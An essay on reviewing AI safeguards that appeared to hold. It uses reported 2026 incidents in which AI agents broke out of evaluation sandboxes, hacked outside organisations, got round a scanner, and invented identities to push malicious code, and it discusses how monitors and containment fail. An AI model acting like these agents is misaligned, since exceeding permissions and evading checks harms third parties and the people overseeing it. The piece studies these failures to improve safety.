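# Learning from AI safeguards that held

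## What it means for an AI safeguard to hold

An AI safeguard is any single measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an artificial intelligence system. Developers usually run several at once, and together these make up containment, which is whatever keeps the system's actions within the limits its developer set. Somebody investigates when containment fails, but developers seldom ask why it appears to work, even though the explanation could be a strong safeguard, a weak test of it or luck. A success review is a structured study of an event that could have done harm but did not. Its purpose is to establish what prevented the harm and how reliably the same thing would prevent it again. The most similar approach outside AI is Safety-II, a school of safety research that studies why work usually goes right.

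### An agent in a sandbox

Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which are language models that work through tasks on their own. An agent writes some reasoning, sends a command to a computer, reads the output and decides on the next command, often for hours. The computer is normally a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions while restricting what code it can run and whether its actions can reach the outside world.

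Isolation of this sort is one layer of containment. Permissions are another, and they determine which files, accounts and services the agent may use and which actions need someone's approval first. Monitors are programs, often language models themselves, that read the agent's activity and flag or block parts of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes monitors that work at different speeds: some screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and others periodically go through stored logs. Speed matters because a monitor that reads yesterday's logs can discover a breach but cannot stop it. There are also human checks, such as users approving steps, engineers answering alerts and reviewers reading proposed code.

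The remaining layer is the model's trained conduct, meaning what it does when nothing outside it would stop it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) treats this as one layer among several. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants secure infrastructure around the model and a model that behaves well when that infrastructure fails.

A reviewer has to establish that a safeguard was in place before asking whether it held, because these layers are rarely all switched on. Testers who want to know the most a model can do often disable the filters that ship with the commercial product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so in the runs its *Incident Report* covers, and it also deliberately left internet access open. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning during many training runs, but had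 not applied them to the evaluations that went wrong in July 2026.

A run leaves behind a transcript, the recorded sequence of the model's inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. Transcripts can be very long. The one Anthropic released from its Claude Mythos 5 model runs to nearly 1,900 actions. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the obvious place to look for a model's reasons, but it has a serious drawback, since models do not write down everything that drives their behaviour. A transcript also leaves out much of the setting. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations preserve changes to the task and to permissions, documentation of the safeguards in place, and the routes by which staff approved or escalated decisions. Without such records, a reader may see that a command failed but not know whether a safeguard stopped it.

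### The events of 2026

Three sets of events in 2026 left unusually detailed public records. Starting on 11 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April. In the most serious, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model's malicious software package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, on 9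 September. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 test runs at AISI took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

### Six explanations for a run without harm

Suppose that a run ends and, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has come to harm. At least six different histories would fit:

1. A barrier stopped an attempt to cross a limit.
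2. A monitor or a person intervened.
3. The model stood down: it stopped a harmful course of action without anything blocking it.
4. The model tried to cross a limit and lacked the skill or the persistence.
5. Nothing challenged the safeguard.
6. A breach occurred and nobody noticed.

A challenge here is an occasion when the system would cross a limit unless the safeguard acted. A safeguard can succeed or fail only when there is a challenge.

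The clearest success is a barrier that blocks an attempt to get past it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example from a test of new safeguards. A model noticed that a resource it had been using was missing and began exploring other machines. It got into some that belonged to the same user, but failed to get into machines belonging to other OpenAI employees, which it had no good reason to try. OpenAI does not name the control that kept it out, but if it was an access restriction, it withstood a real attempt. The new monitoring missed the episode, which OpenAI rated as low in severity. One blocked attempt is weak evidence, though. In another case from the same post, a scanner blocked a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, but the model then found a way past the scanner, so judging by the first attempt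 alone would have counted the scanner as a success.

In the worst of the AISI actions, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, so the human check worked, but only after every layer that should have acted earlier had failed. AISI says that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Its security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July over unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour, but some of the activity had already been going on for days.

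Standing down is harder to assess, because a model that does it once may not do it again. During the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents found the message board where others were coordinating and declined to join in. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". If trained conduct counts as a safeguard, it worked here. In another case, an internal Anthropic model broke into outside systems, recognised that one target was a real company, and stopped. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from that point in the transcript (a method called resampling), and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the restarts, though Anthropic notes that it might still have stopped later. A safeguard that acts so rarely when it matters is not reliable, and in this case it acted only after the break-in. Until someone measures how often a model stands down, a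 single instance is a provisional success at most.

When a model fails to get past a safeguard, an observer can hardly tell whether the safeguard is strong or the model lacks skill. In one OpenAI evaluation, the project's public instructions told participants to post their results to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the sandbox blocked external access. Earlier models gave up on posting. A newer, more persistent model searched for an hour, found a vulnerability in the sandbox and posted its result. If the vulnerability was already there when the earlier models tried, their failure to post reflected their own limits and was little evidence that the sandbox was secure.

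*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a larger example, though it tested attacking ability rather than containment. AISI built a simulated company network with professional help and did not plant a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours. The result shows that a network that stopped every attempt by one model can soon fail against newer ones. It does not show that such models can defeat any well-defended organisation, because the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection, and a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

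A barrier is only strong relative to an attacker, so a failed attempt may reflect a strong barrier or a weak attacker. Reviewers can generalize further from the failure if they know why it happened. If they know that the agent held no valid credential and had no other route, for example, they have some grounds for expecting the next model to fail too. If they know only that the agent looked for an opening and found none, their finding applies only to that agent with that much time, and it should not be recorded as a success for the safeguard.

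Often a safeguard is never challenged. AISI reports that its agents did not try to break out of the sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems. This is good news, but it means the 122 runs provide no evidence about the sandbox's strength. AISI similarly concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

Whether a run contains a challenge seems to depend heavily on the task. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An agent that can finish its work in the intended way has less reason to push at its limits, so even a large number of uneventful runs on easy tasks may contain hardly any challenges. However, some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even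 when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A run without a challenge is best recorded as no result rather than as a success or a failure.

A safeguard can also appear to have held because nobody noticed the breach. Anthropic's January incident was not found in the company's records until August. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained it, and staff found that set only while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Victims may not notice a breach either. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the activity. Detecting a breach also does little good if the information isn't passed on. An internal team at OpenAI observed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July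 did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the evaluations resumed.

Automated monitoring alone leaves wide gaps even in ordinary operations. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such gaps limit what a clean search can show. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That statement is useful, but only as reliable as the scan. Until August, Anthropic could have said the same of its January evaluations.

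Several of these histories can occur in one run. In the AISI agent's attempt on the open-source project, trained conduct failed, the sandbox was not challenged, and the maintainer's check held. The question of whether "containment held" in that run has no good answer because it doesn't specify which safeguard faced which challenge.

### Incidents, near misses and uneventful runs

A coarser division sorts events by outcome. An incident is an event in which harm occurred, and unauthorised entry into someone else's systems counts as harm in itself. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether because of a safeguard or by chance. An uneventful run is one in which no possibility of harm arose. An undetected breach can be mistaken for an uneventful run because the two look the same.

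The definition of a near miss rightly includes chance. In one case that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, a model working on a machine full of stuck processes issued a command that would have shut down everything it had permission to shut down. The command timed out and never ran. This episode does not fit neatly under any of the six explanations. The closest is that a barrier stopped the attempt, but nobody had designed the time-out to protect against this.

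Official definitions differ on whether an incident requires harm, as Sidhu and colleagues show. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act both require that harm has happened, which excludes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts a "near harm event". California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers some conduct that precedes any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, though it exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. Three United States agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, these define a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or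 on human oversight, without an operator or an adversary directing it. Because this definition depends on whether the agent crossed a limit, one event can be both a control incident and a near miss.

People in the field use "incident" and "near-miss" just as loosely. AISI called its July events an incident although it found no harm. METR calls two attacks by outsiders on its own systems "near-misses". In one of them, the attackers stole an access key and used up a substantial amount of credit, which a stricter reader would call a small incident.

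The choice of definition affects which successes people hear about. Mature high-risk industries track near misses as part of their detection systems, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The maintainer's refusal, the agents that declined to join the others and the internal model that stopped at a real company all became public because someone was investigating a failure.

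## The argument for studying what went right

Safety investigators usually start from an accident. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher in Denmark, argues that this ignores most of the evidence, because even dangerous work nearly always goes well. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) brought his argument to European aviation just after the industry's safest year on record at the time. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite adapted it for health care in a 2015 paper of the same title.

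### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the usual view that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators who take this view look for the part that failed, then remove the cause or add a barrier. In Safety-II, safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process that fails once in 10,000 times. Safety-I investigators would explain the one failure but not the 9,999 successes.

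They also point out that Safety-I makes success hard to measure. If safety means an absence of accidents, a perfectly safe system has nothing to count, and its managers cannot show that their precautions made the difference. Developers whose AI systems have caused no known harm are in the same position.

Safety-II distinguishes work as planned, which procedures describe, from work as done, which is what people do when time, information or equipment runs short. Some clinical guidelines run to fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied a whole guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone, so doctors adjust how they work. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally several combine badly and somebody gets hurt. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that success and failure come about in the same way, and that investigators should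 find out how a task normally succeeds before asking why it failed.

AI developers' practices also differ from their plans. A reviewer who knew only that OpenAI had monitors for models' reasoning could have credited those monitors for the lack of incidents in an evaluation they did not cover.

### What failures alone cannot show

Part of the argument is logical, so it holds even if Hollnagel is wrong about how accidents happen. A reviewer who sees only failures cannot tell which features of those failures are also common in successes. Reviewing only failures is a mistake known as selecting on the outcome.

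Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times, and it crosses a limit in 20 runs. Investigators read those 20 transcripts and find that in 18 the instructions told the agent to keep trying until it succeeded, which looks like the cause. They also notice that in 12 of the 20 the agent lacked a tool that the task required. Somebody then reads the transcripts of the 980 runs in which the agent stayed within the limit.

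| Feature of the run | Among the 20 runs that crossed a limit | Among the 980 that did not | Crossing rate with the feature | Crossing rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep trying | 18 (90%) | 882 (90%) | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| Missing tool | 12 (60%) | 98 (10%) | 12 of 110 (10.9%) | 8 of 890 (0.9%) |

The instruction was just as common in the runs that went well, and agents crossed a limit 2% of the time with or without it. The tool was missing in fewer of the failures, but it was rarely missing in the runs that went well, and agents without it crossed a limit about twelve times as often. Investigators who read only the failures would probably have rewritten the instructions first.

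The table does not completely rule out the instruction as a cause, because the instruction might matter only when a tool is missing. Hollnagel and colleagues think combinations like this cause many accidents. Suppose 99 of the 110 runs with a missing tool also had the instruction, and all 12 crossings among the 110 came from those 99. The crossing rate is then 12% with the instruction and zero in the 11 runs without it. But even if the instruction made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that all 11 runs stayed within limits, so the reviewer would need more runs to decide.

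A difference in rates doesn't establish a cause either, since the tasks with missing tools may also have been the hardest. To judge a safeguard rather than a suspected cause, a reviewer should count only the runs that contained a challenge.

The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face agents' message board. Never-solved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed there, which would mean little if we didn't know that they made up only 22% of the whole evaluation.

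Collections of AI incidents usually omit the cases where the same conditions were present and no harm followed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which reconstructs reported incidents involving AI agents, traces 23 of 72 harmful incidents in real use to a wrong target and 21 to unchecked authority. Those counts are a good reason to restrict what agents can do, but they don't show how risky unchecked authority is, because they leave out the agents that had it and did no harm. The study gets closer to causes by rerunning sessions with one element changed, and it recommends that benchmark builders pair each condition with a matched control. It could not reproduce 12 of its cases, mostly because the original reports omitted what led up to the harmful step. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that the overall share of its 487 events that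 caused actual harm reflects which events were collected, not how risky deployed agents are.

A reviewer who studied only successes would make the same mistake in reverse, since a safeguard present in every success may also have been present in every failure. The argument therefore supports comparing successes with failures rather than favoring successes. But if successes and failures happened in the same way, as Hollnagel's claim literally says, a comparison would find nothing. He more plausibly means that the same kinds of adjustment occur in both, and that the outcome depends on how they combine.

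### High-reliability organisations

Another line of research studies organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, associates it with a group at Berkeley that calls them high-reliability organisations. Such organisations do make mistakes but, as Cooper (2020) summarises it in *The Emperor has no clothes*, they are distinctive because errors do not disable them.

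These organisations take weak signals seriously. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains that they spread word of an anomaly or near miss throughout the organisation, rather than along a fixed reporting path, in the hope that someone with the right expertise will see it. At OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, one team's observations did not inform the leaders who later needed them.

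They also treat recovery from failure as part of reliability, as *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) describes. A success review can do the same by examining what happened after the first failure, including who noticed, how quickly, and whether they could still undo the damage. Recording AISI's July runs simply as failures or as successes would omit either the staff's quick response to the alarm or the days of activity before it.

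The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected on the outcome by choosing organisations that already had low accident rates. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claims that organisations which followed the principles "religiously" were involved in some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But these two disasters are also a selected sample. To find out whether the habits prevent accidents, researchers would need accident rates for comparable organisations with and without them.

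Leveson also objects that reliability and safety are different properties. A gun fires as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but it is less safe in the mall. Dulac, Marais and Leveson had already concluded in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the research was of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

### Leveson's defence of design

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) mainly criticizes Safety-II. It objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Engineers identify hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to a loss, and try to design them out before an accident happens. For example, a hospital worried that staff might connect a feeding tube to an oxygen line can buy tubes that don't fit together. If that is impractical, it can make the mistake less likely, or at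 least easy to detect and reverse.

She appears to be right about engineering, although Hollnagel and colleagues do include risk assessment in their account of Safety-I. Lawton (2018) makes a milder version of the point for hospitals in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, arguing that poor practice of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss it. None of this weakens the case for success reviews, which depends on whether AI developers learn enough from their uneventful runs, not on what other engineers have done.

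Her complaint about vagueness matters more in practice. Many things can "go right" without making anybody safer. For example, a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste. A reviewer can avoid this problem by naming the hazard and the safeguard before looking at the outcome. The reviewer would then count it as a result that an agent tried to use another employee's machine and the access restriction stopped it, but not that the agent completed its task.

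Leveson also thinks Safety-II relies on human adaptability and neglects the design that makes it possible. People can rescue a situation only if the system shows them in time that something is wrong and gives them a way to intervene. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, highly trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the basement that housed the electrical equipment they needed. Resilience engineers, the school that produced Safety-II, reply that every design is incomplete, so people must fill the gaps. These improvisations usually help and sometimes cause incidents, but investigators who arrive after an incident often notice only the harmful ones. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) summarises this reply.

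Reviewers can accept both positions if they treat an improvised rescue as evidence of a gap in the design. The maintainer who rejected an AISI agent's malicious code deserves credit, but the most important finding for the next run is that every earlier safeguard had failed.

Finally, Leveson doubts that investigators can learn much from successes. She argues that they already know why brakes usually stop a car and why pilots usually fly correctly, because somebody designed the brakes and trained the pilots. Her argument seems right for a network restriction, since an engineer can state why it works, but it is much less convincing for an AI model's trained conduct. Anthropic trained the internal model that stopped at a real company, yet had to use resampling to learn how rarely the model would back off promptly. Leveson ranks learning from success well below learning from failure or from carefully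 designed experiments. Restarting a model to test its success is an experiment, so a review that includes this test comes closer to her standard than one that only describes what happened.

### Cooper's demand for evidence

Dominic Cooper, a specialist in workplace safety, makes the simpler objection that nobody has shown Safety-II works. In 2020 he could find no published, peer-reviewed evidence that it, or the related schools he groups with it as the "New View", reduced incidents or injuries. He adds that the New View has only one method of its own, a technique for analysing how variations in a system's functions interact, and otherwise borrows existing ones. If injuries fell at a company that adopted Safety-II, nobody could tell whether the new ideas or the old methods had caused the drop. According to Cooper, even the gap between planned and actual work was already familiar, because techniques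 for analysing jobs have taken it into account since the 1960s.

Some of Cooper's evidence bears directly on success reviews. Since 1994, the Australian construction industry has used "positive performance indicators", which measure what a firm does to manage safety. He reports that these seldom have a reliable link to safety outcomes. An AI developer that counted its active monitors or completed reviews could expect the same weak link. Cooper also warns that high success rates can be misleading. In 2019, 5,333 of roughly 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. At a survival rate of 99.9%, 125,000 would have died.

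Cooper's other comparison is less persuasive. He describes deep-sea fishing, where captains who decide alone keep working in worsening conditions, as the New View in action. He notes that fatal incident rates halve where formal safety structures exist. But Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and say that many existing practices can continue. Safety Differently's *What Safety-II Isn't*, a defence by a proponent, also describes Safety-II as covering all outcomes, including failures.

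Defenders can also reply that the rest of safety science doesn't have much evidence either. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) blames the field's stagnation on a lack of empirical progress, and recommends that researchers study ordinary work instead of accidents. That supports studying what went right, but the field's lack of evidence doesn't answer Cooper's objection, which stands until someone measures whether reviewing successes reduces harm. AI developers are unusually well placed to measure this because, unlike hospitals with patients, they can run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times.

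### Complacency

The most serious worry is that studying successes could make an organisation less safe. Leveson says most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings. People see no losses and believe the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. They skip a precaution, nothing happens, and they conclude that skipping it is safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with a change in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose.

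People can also mistake a system's success in one setting for evidence that it will work in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence to use it on the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. An AI developer would make the same mistake by treating a safeguard that contained one model as proven against the next.

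Hollnagel and colleagues anticipate the danger of complacency. They tell organisations to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure" and to resist confirmation bias and optimism. This is sound advice, but it may not be enough to change how people react. The next section covers experiments on near misses that test whether people do become complacent. Hollnagel and colleagues also mention "good news" reviews that politicians and chief executives commission to get favourable press. A developer reviewing its own safeguards would have a similar motive.

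Leveson describes a hospital patient who was harmed because nobody gave a necessary drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and its absence had never mattered, but this operation was new to the hospital and required it. The doctor and the nurse each thought somebody else was responsible. A reviewer who counted the earlier good outcomes would have concluded that preparation for surgery was working, but could have found the gap in advance by asking what would ensure that a patient who needed the drug got it. The objection is therefore strong against celebrating or counting successes, but weaker against a review that is free to conclude that a success was luck.

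### How far the ideas carry over to AI

Several authors have brought these ideas into computing. Dietterich argued in 2018 that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organisation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by contrast, applies Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety to AI. For software more generally, *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) draws on resilience engineering's principle that both successes and failures need study.

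In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) urge organisations to "institutionalize near-miss learning", as high-reliability systems do. They also warn of what they call calibration debt, in which repeated satisfactory use makes people rely on an AI system faster than the evidence justifies. Kroll and colleagues (2026) want organisations to evaluate themselves critically after near misses as well as after safety violations.

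The case in both papers rests largely on analogy. Kasneci and Kasneci present theirs as a perspective piece, with no new benchmark or estimate of how common the problems are. Kroll and colleagues argue from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where some people knew of the risk beforehand and the organisation did not act. Those cases, too, were chosen for their outcome, so we can't tell from them how often organisations ignore a warning and no disaster follows. They are also more direct evidence for acting on warnings than for studying safeguards that held.

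The analogy works best for the people around an AI system. Engineers who answer alerts and maintainers who review code adapt to circumstances much as nurses and pilots do, and safety reviewers can study their work in much the same way.

The argument is weakest when applied to the agent itself. Hollnagel and colleagues regard variation in how people work as a resource, and write that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". Containment consists largely of such constraints. The OpenAI model that found a way out of its sandbox was also adapting to conditions, and that was what made it dangerous. Leveson's example of the locked cockpit door fits better. The lock will occasionally keep out someone who should get in, as it did when a Germanwings co-pilot shut out his captain and crashed the aircraft, but airlines have good reason to keep it.

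Hollnagel and colleagues exempt technology from much of their argument. They accept that a technological component either works or fails, so by their own account a Safety-I investigation suits a sandbox or an access restriction. A model's trained conduct is harder to classify because it belongs to a machine but varies with the situation, and no specification lists everything the model will do. Their advice to study ordinary successful behaviour is probably most useful for this safeguard, because developers understand it least. Developers can follow that advice without assuming that a model has a clinician's judgement.

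## Experiments on how people learn from success and near misses

Nobody has shown that Safety-II reduces accidents, but researchers in psychology and management have tested some of the ideas behind it, including whether people perform better after reviewing their successes and whether a near miss makes them more or less careful. Some ran experiments, while others searched years of operating records for signs that people had learned from past events.

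### Soldiers who reviewed their successes

*After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) reports a field experiment in an elite unit of the Israeli army. The unit was known for its rigorous reviews, but commanders mostly asked soldiers what had gone wrong. Focusing on failures is common. In an earlier study that Ellis and Davidi describe, managers recommended more intensive reviews for events that had turned out worse, and saw a need for new controls only after bad outcomes.

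The experiment involved 98 male soldiers aged 18 to 20, in two companies taking the same navigation course. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route and then walked it alone, trying to reach about five points as fast as he could without opening a map. A commander then spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with him. In the second week, commanders in one company continued to ask only about failures, while those in the other asked about the decisions behind both failures and successes. The reviews took about as long in both companies, so the soldiers who discussed their successes did not get more coaching time.

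The army scored soldiers mainly on how many points they reached and how fast. Ellis and Davidi could use the scores of 76 soldiers. The averages for the three exercises that followed the change were:

| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

Both companies improved even though the exercises became harder, but the company that also reviewed successes gained 30 points, and the other gained 17. Ellis and Davidi treat this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic (F = 3.795, with 1 and 74 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

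The company that reviewed successes also began with lower scores, so it may partly have been catching up. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company, but its final lead of five points is only about one standard error if each company contributed half the scores, so chance could easily have produced it. The army had assigned soldiers to companies at random, but each company received only one kind of review, so better commanders or better weather during one company's training week could have produced much the same scores. Davidi sat in on every review and knew what the experiment was meant to show.

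Interviews with ten soldiers from each company gave a clearer result. Before the change, soldiers named about seven causes for a failure and about four for a success. After a week of reviewing successes, soldiers in one company named 7.3 causes for a success, while those in the other still named 4.0. The second company adopted the new reviews two months later, and its figure rose to 7.1, although with so few soldiers this rise fell just short of significance. Soldiers who had reviewed their successes also talked more about planning and preparation. The reviews therefore seem to have made soldiers think harder about why things went well. But nobody checked whether their explanations were correct, so the extra causes they named may not mean they learned more.

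The army refused to allow a group that reviewed only successes or a group with no reviews. The experiment therefore gives some support for reviewing successes as well as failures, but none for reviewing successes instead of failures. Ellis and Davidi argue that reviewing successes is needed when people cannot tell whether they succeeded through ability or luck, and when errors have extremely serious consequences. Both conditions apply to containing AI systems.

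### How near misses reassure people

The soldiers usually knew whether they had succeeded. A near miss is more ambiguous, because the outcome is good but the events leading up to it are not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, count an event as a near miss only if chance played a role in averting failure. Their definition therefore excludes cases in which a safeguard worked without any luck.

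In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both students and people who worked for NASA, the American space agency, rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by how sensible it was given what the decision-maker knew. Ellis and Davidi cite earlier research in which managers treated the outcome as the most important measure of a decision's quality.

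Outcome bias is a problem for anyone reviewing an AI safeguard. Suppose two engineers each give an agent a permission it doesn't need, and only one of the agents misuses it. Both engineers made the same mistake, but a biased reviewer would probably investigate only the one whose agent misused the permission.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, described in the online supplement, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about a near miss. In these experiments, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. If so, a reviewer cannot detect complacency just by asking colleagues to estimate the probability of an accident, because their estimates may stay the same while their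 decisions become riskier.

Later research has produced mixed results. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, giving too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that narrowly avoided losses changed how participants bought and sold insurance when they were uncertain about what others would do, but not how they valued it individually. In hurricane research by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague, reported in Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had experienced near misses took fewer precautions. But Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a field study from 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed.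 The researchers found no evidence that Bertha's false alarm had made residents less willing to evacuate.

### Resilient and vulnerable readings

People can interpret the same near miss as a sign of resilience or vulnerability. Suppose a hurricane heading for a town turns away at the last moment. A resident who sees this as a disaster that did not happen may conclude that the town can cope with hurricanes. One who sees it as a disaster that almost happened will recognize that only the change of direction saved the town.

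Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested how people's interpretations of near misses affect decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a sign of resilience underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. Seeing it as a sign of vulnerability counteracted this effect. The pattern was similar among people with different levels of real expertise, so experience of a hazard does not seem to be enough to stop people from underestimating it after a near miss.

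It is less clear how much the vulnerable reading helps. Tinsley and colleagues write that it encourages people to take more precautions. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, summarises their research as showing that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take precautions about as often as people who hear about no near miss. Both descriptions can be true if "more" means more than people who adopted the resilient reading. In that case, describing an event as an almost-disaster removes false reassurance but does not make people more careful than if they had heard about no near miss.

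In these experiments, the resilient reading was a mistake because chance decided the outcomes. Outside a laboratory it may be correct. The OpenAI model that issued a sweeping shutdown command did no damage because the command happened to time out, so the vulnerable reading fits that case. If an access restriction stopped the model that tried to enter other employees' machines, the resilient reading fits better, at least for that restriction. A reviewer who described both events as disasters that almost happened would get people's attention but would then be wrong about the second. Reviewers therefore need to find out what prevented the harm before deciding how to describe an event.

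### When reassurance is reasonable

Sandman also points out that feeling safer after a near miss can be rational. If people do not know how often a dangerous practice leads to an accident, each time they do it without an accident is evidence that accidents are rare.

For example, suppose a team thinks it equally likely that a practice causes an accident 1% of the time or 20% of the time. Its initial estimate of the risk is the average, 10.5%. The team then follows the practice ten times without an accident. The chance of this is about 90% if the true risk is 1%, but only 11% if it is 20%. The team should now be about 89% confident in the lower figure, and its estimate of the risk should fall to about 3%.

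If the team had known from the start that the risk was 10%, ten lucky escapes should not have changed its estimate. Sandman thinks this explains why safety professionals and other employees interpret near misses differently. The professionals believe they already know how dangerous the practice is, so a near miss reminds them of the danger. Other employees are still working out the risk, so they count the same event as evidence of safety.

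AI developers are usually more like the other employees, because they do not know how often a given safeguard fails. They can therefore reasonably take some reassurance when harm is avoided, but only if conditions stay the same. Sandman gives the example of nurses, who all know of lapses in infection control that infected nobody. Many conclude that the procedures leave room for error, which is dangerous when they encounter a disease that leaves less, such as Ebola. Similarly, a developer's earlier near misses could be irrelevant to a more capable AI model.

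### Records from surgery, rockets and airlines

Experiments last days or weeks, and participants usually have little at stake. Operating records cover years of work in which failure has real consequences, but researchers who use them cannot decide who succeeds and who fails.

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) studied 71 heart surgeons over ten years as they learned a minimally invasive technique. The surgeons performed more than 6,500 procedures, and a procedure counted as a failure if the patient died. KC and colleagues found that surgeons' own successes were more strongly related to later improvement than their own failures, while the reverse was true of their colleagues' successes and failures. Surgeons also learned more from their own failures if they had more past successes or if their colleagues had more failures.

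KC and colleagues explain this by how people assign credit and blame. Surgeons tend to attribute their own successes to skill and effort, which motivates them to keep improving, and their own failures to circumstances such as a very sick patient. They do the opposite with other surgeons, seeing failures as avoidable mistakes and successes as luck. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from psychological theory, and records of operations and deaths do not show what surgeons were thinking.

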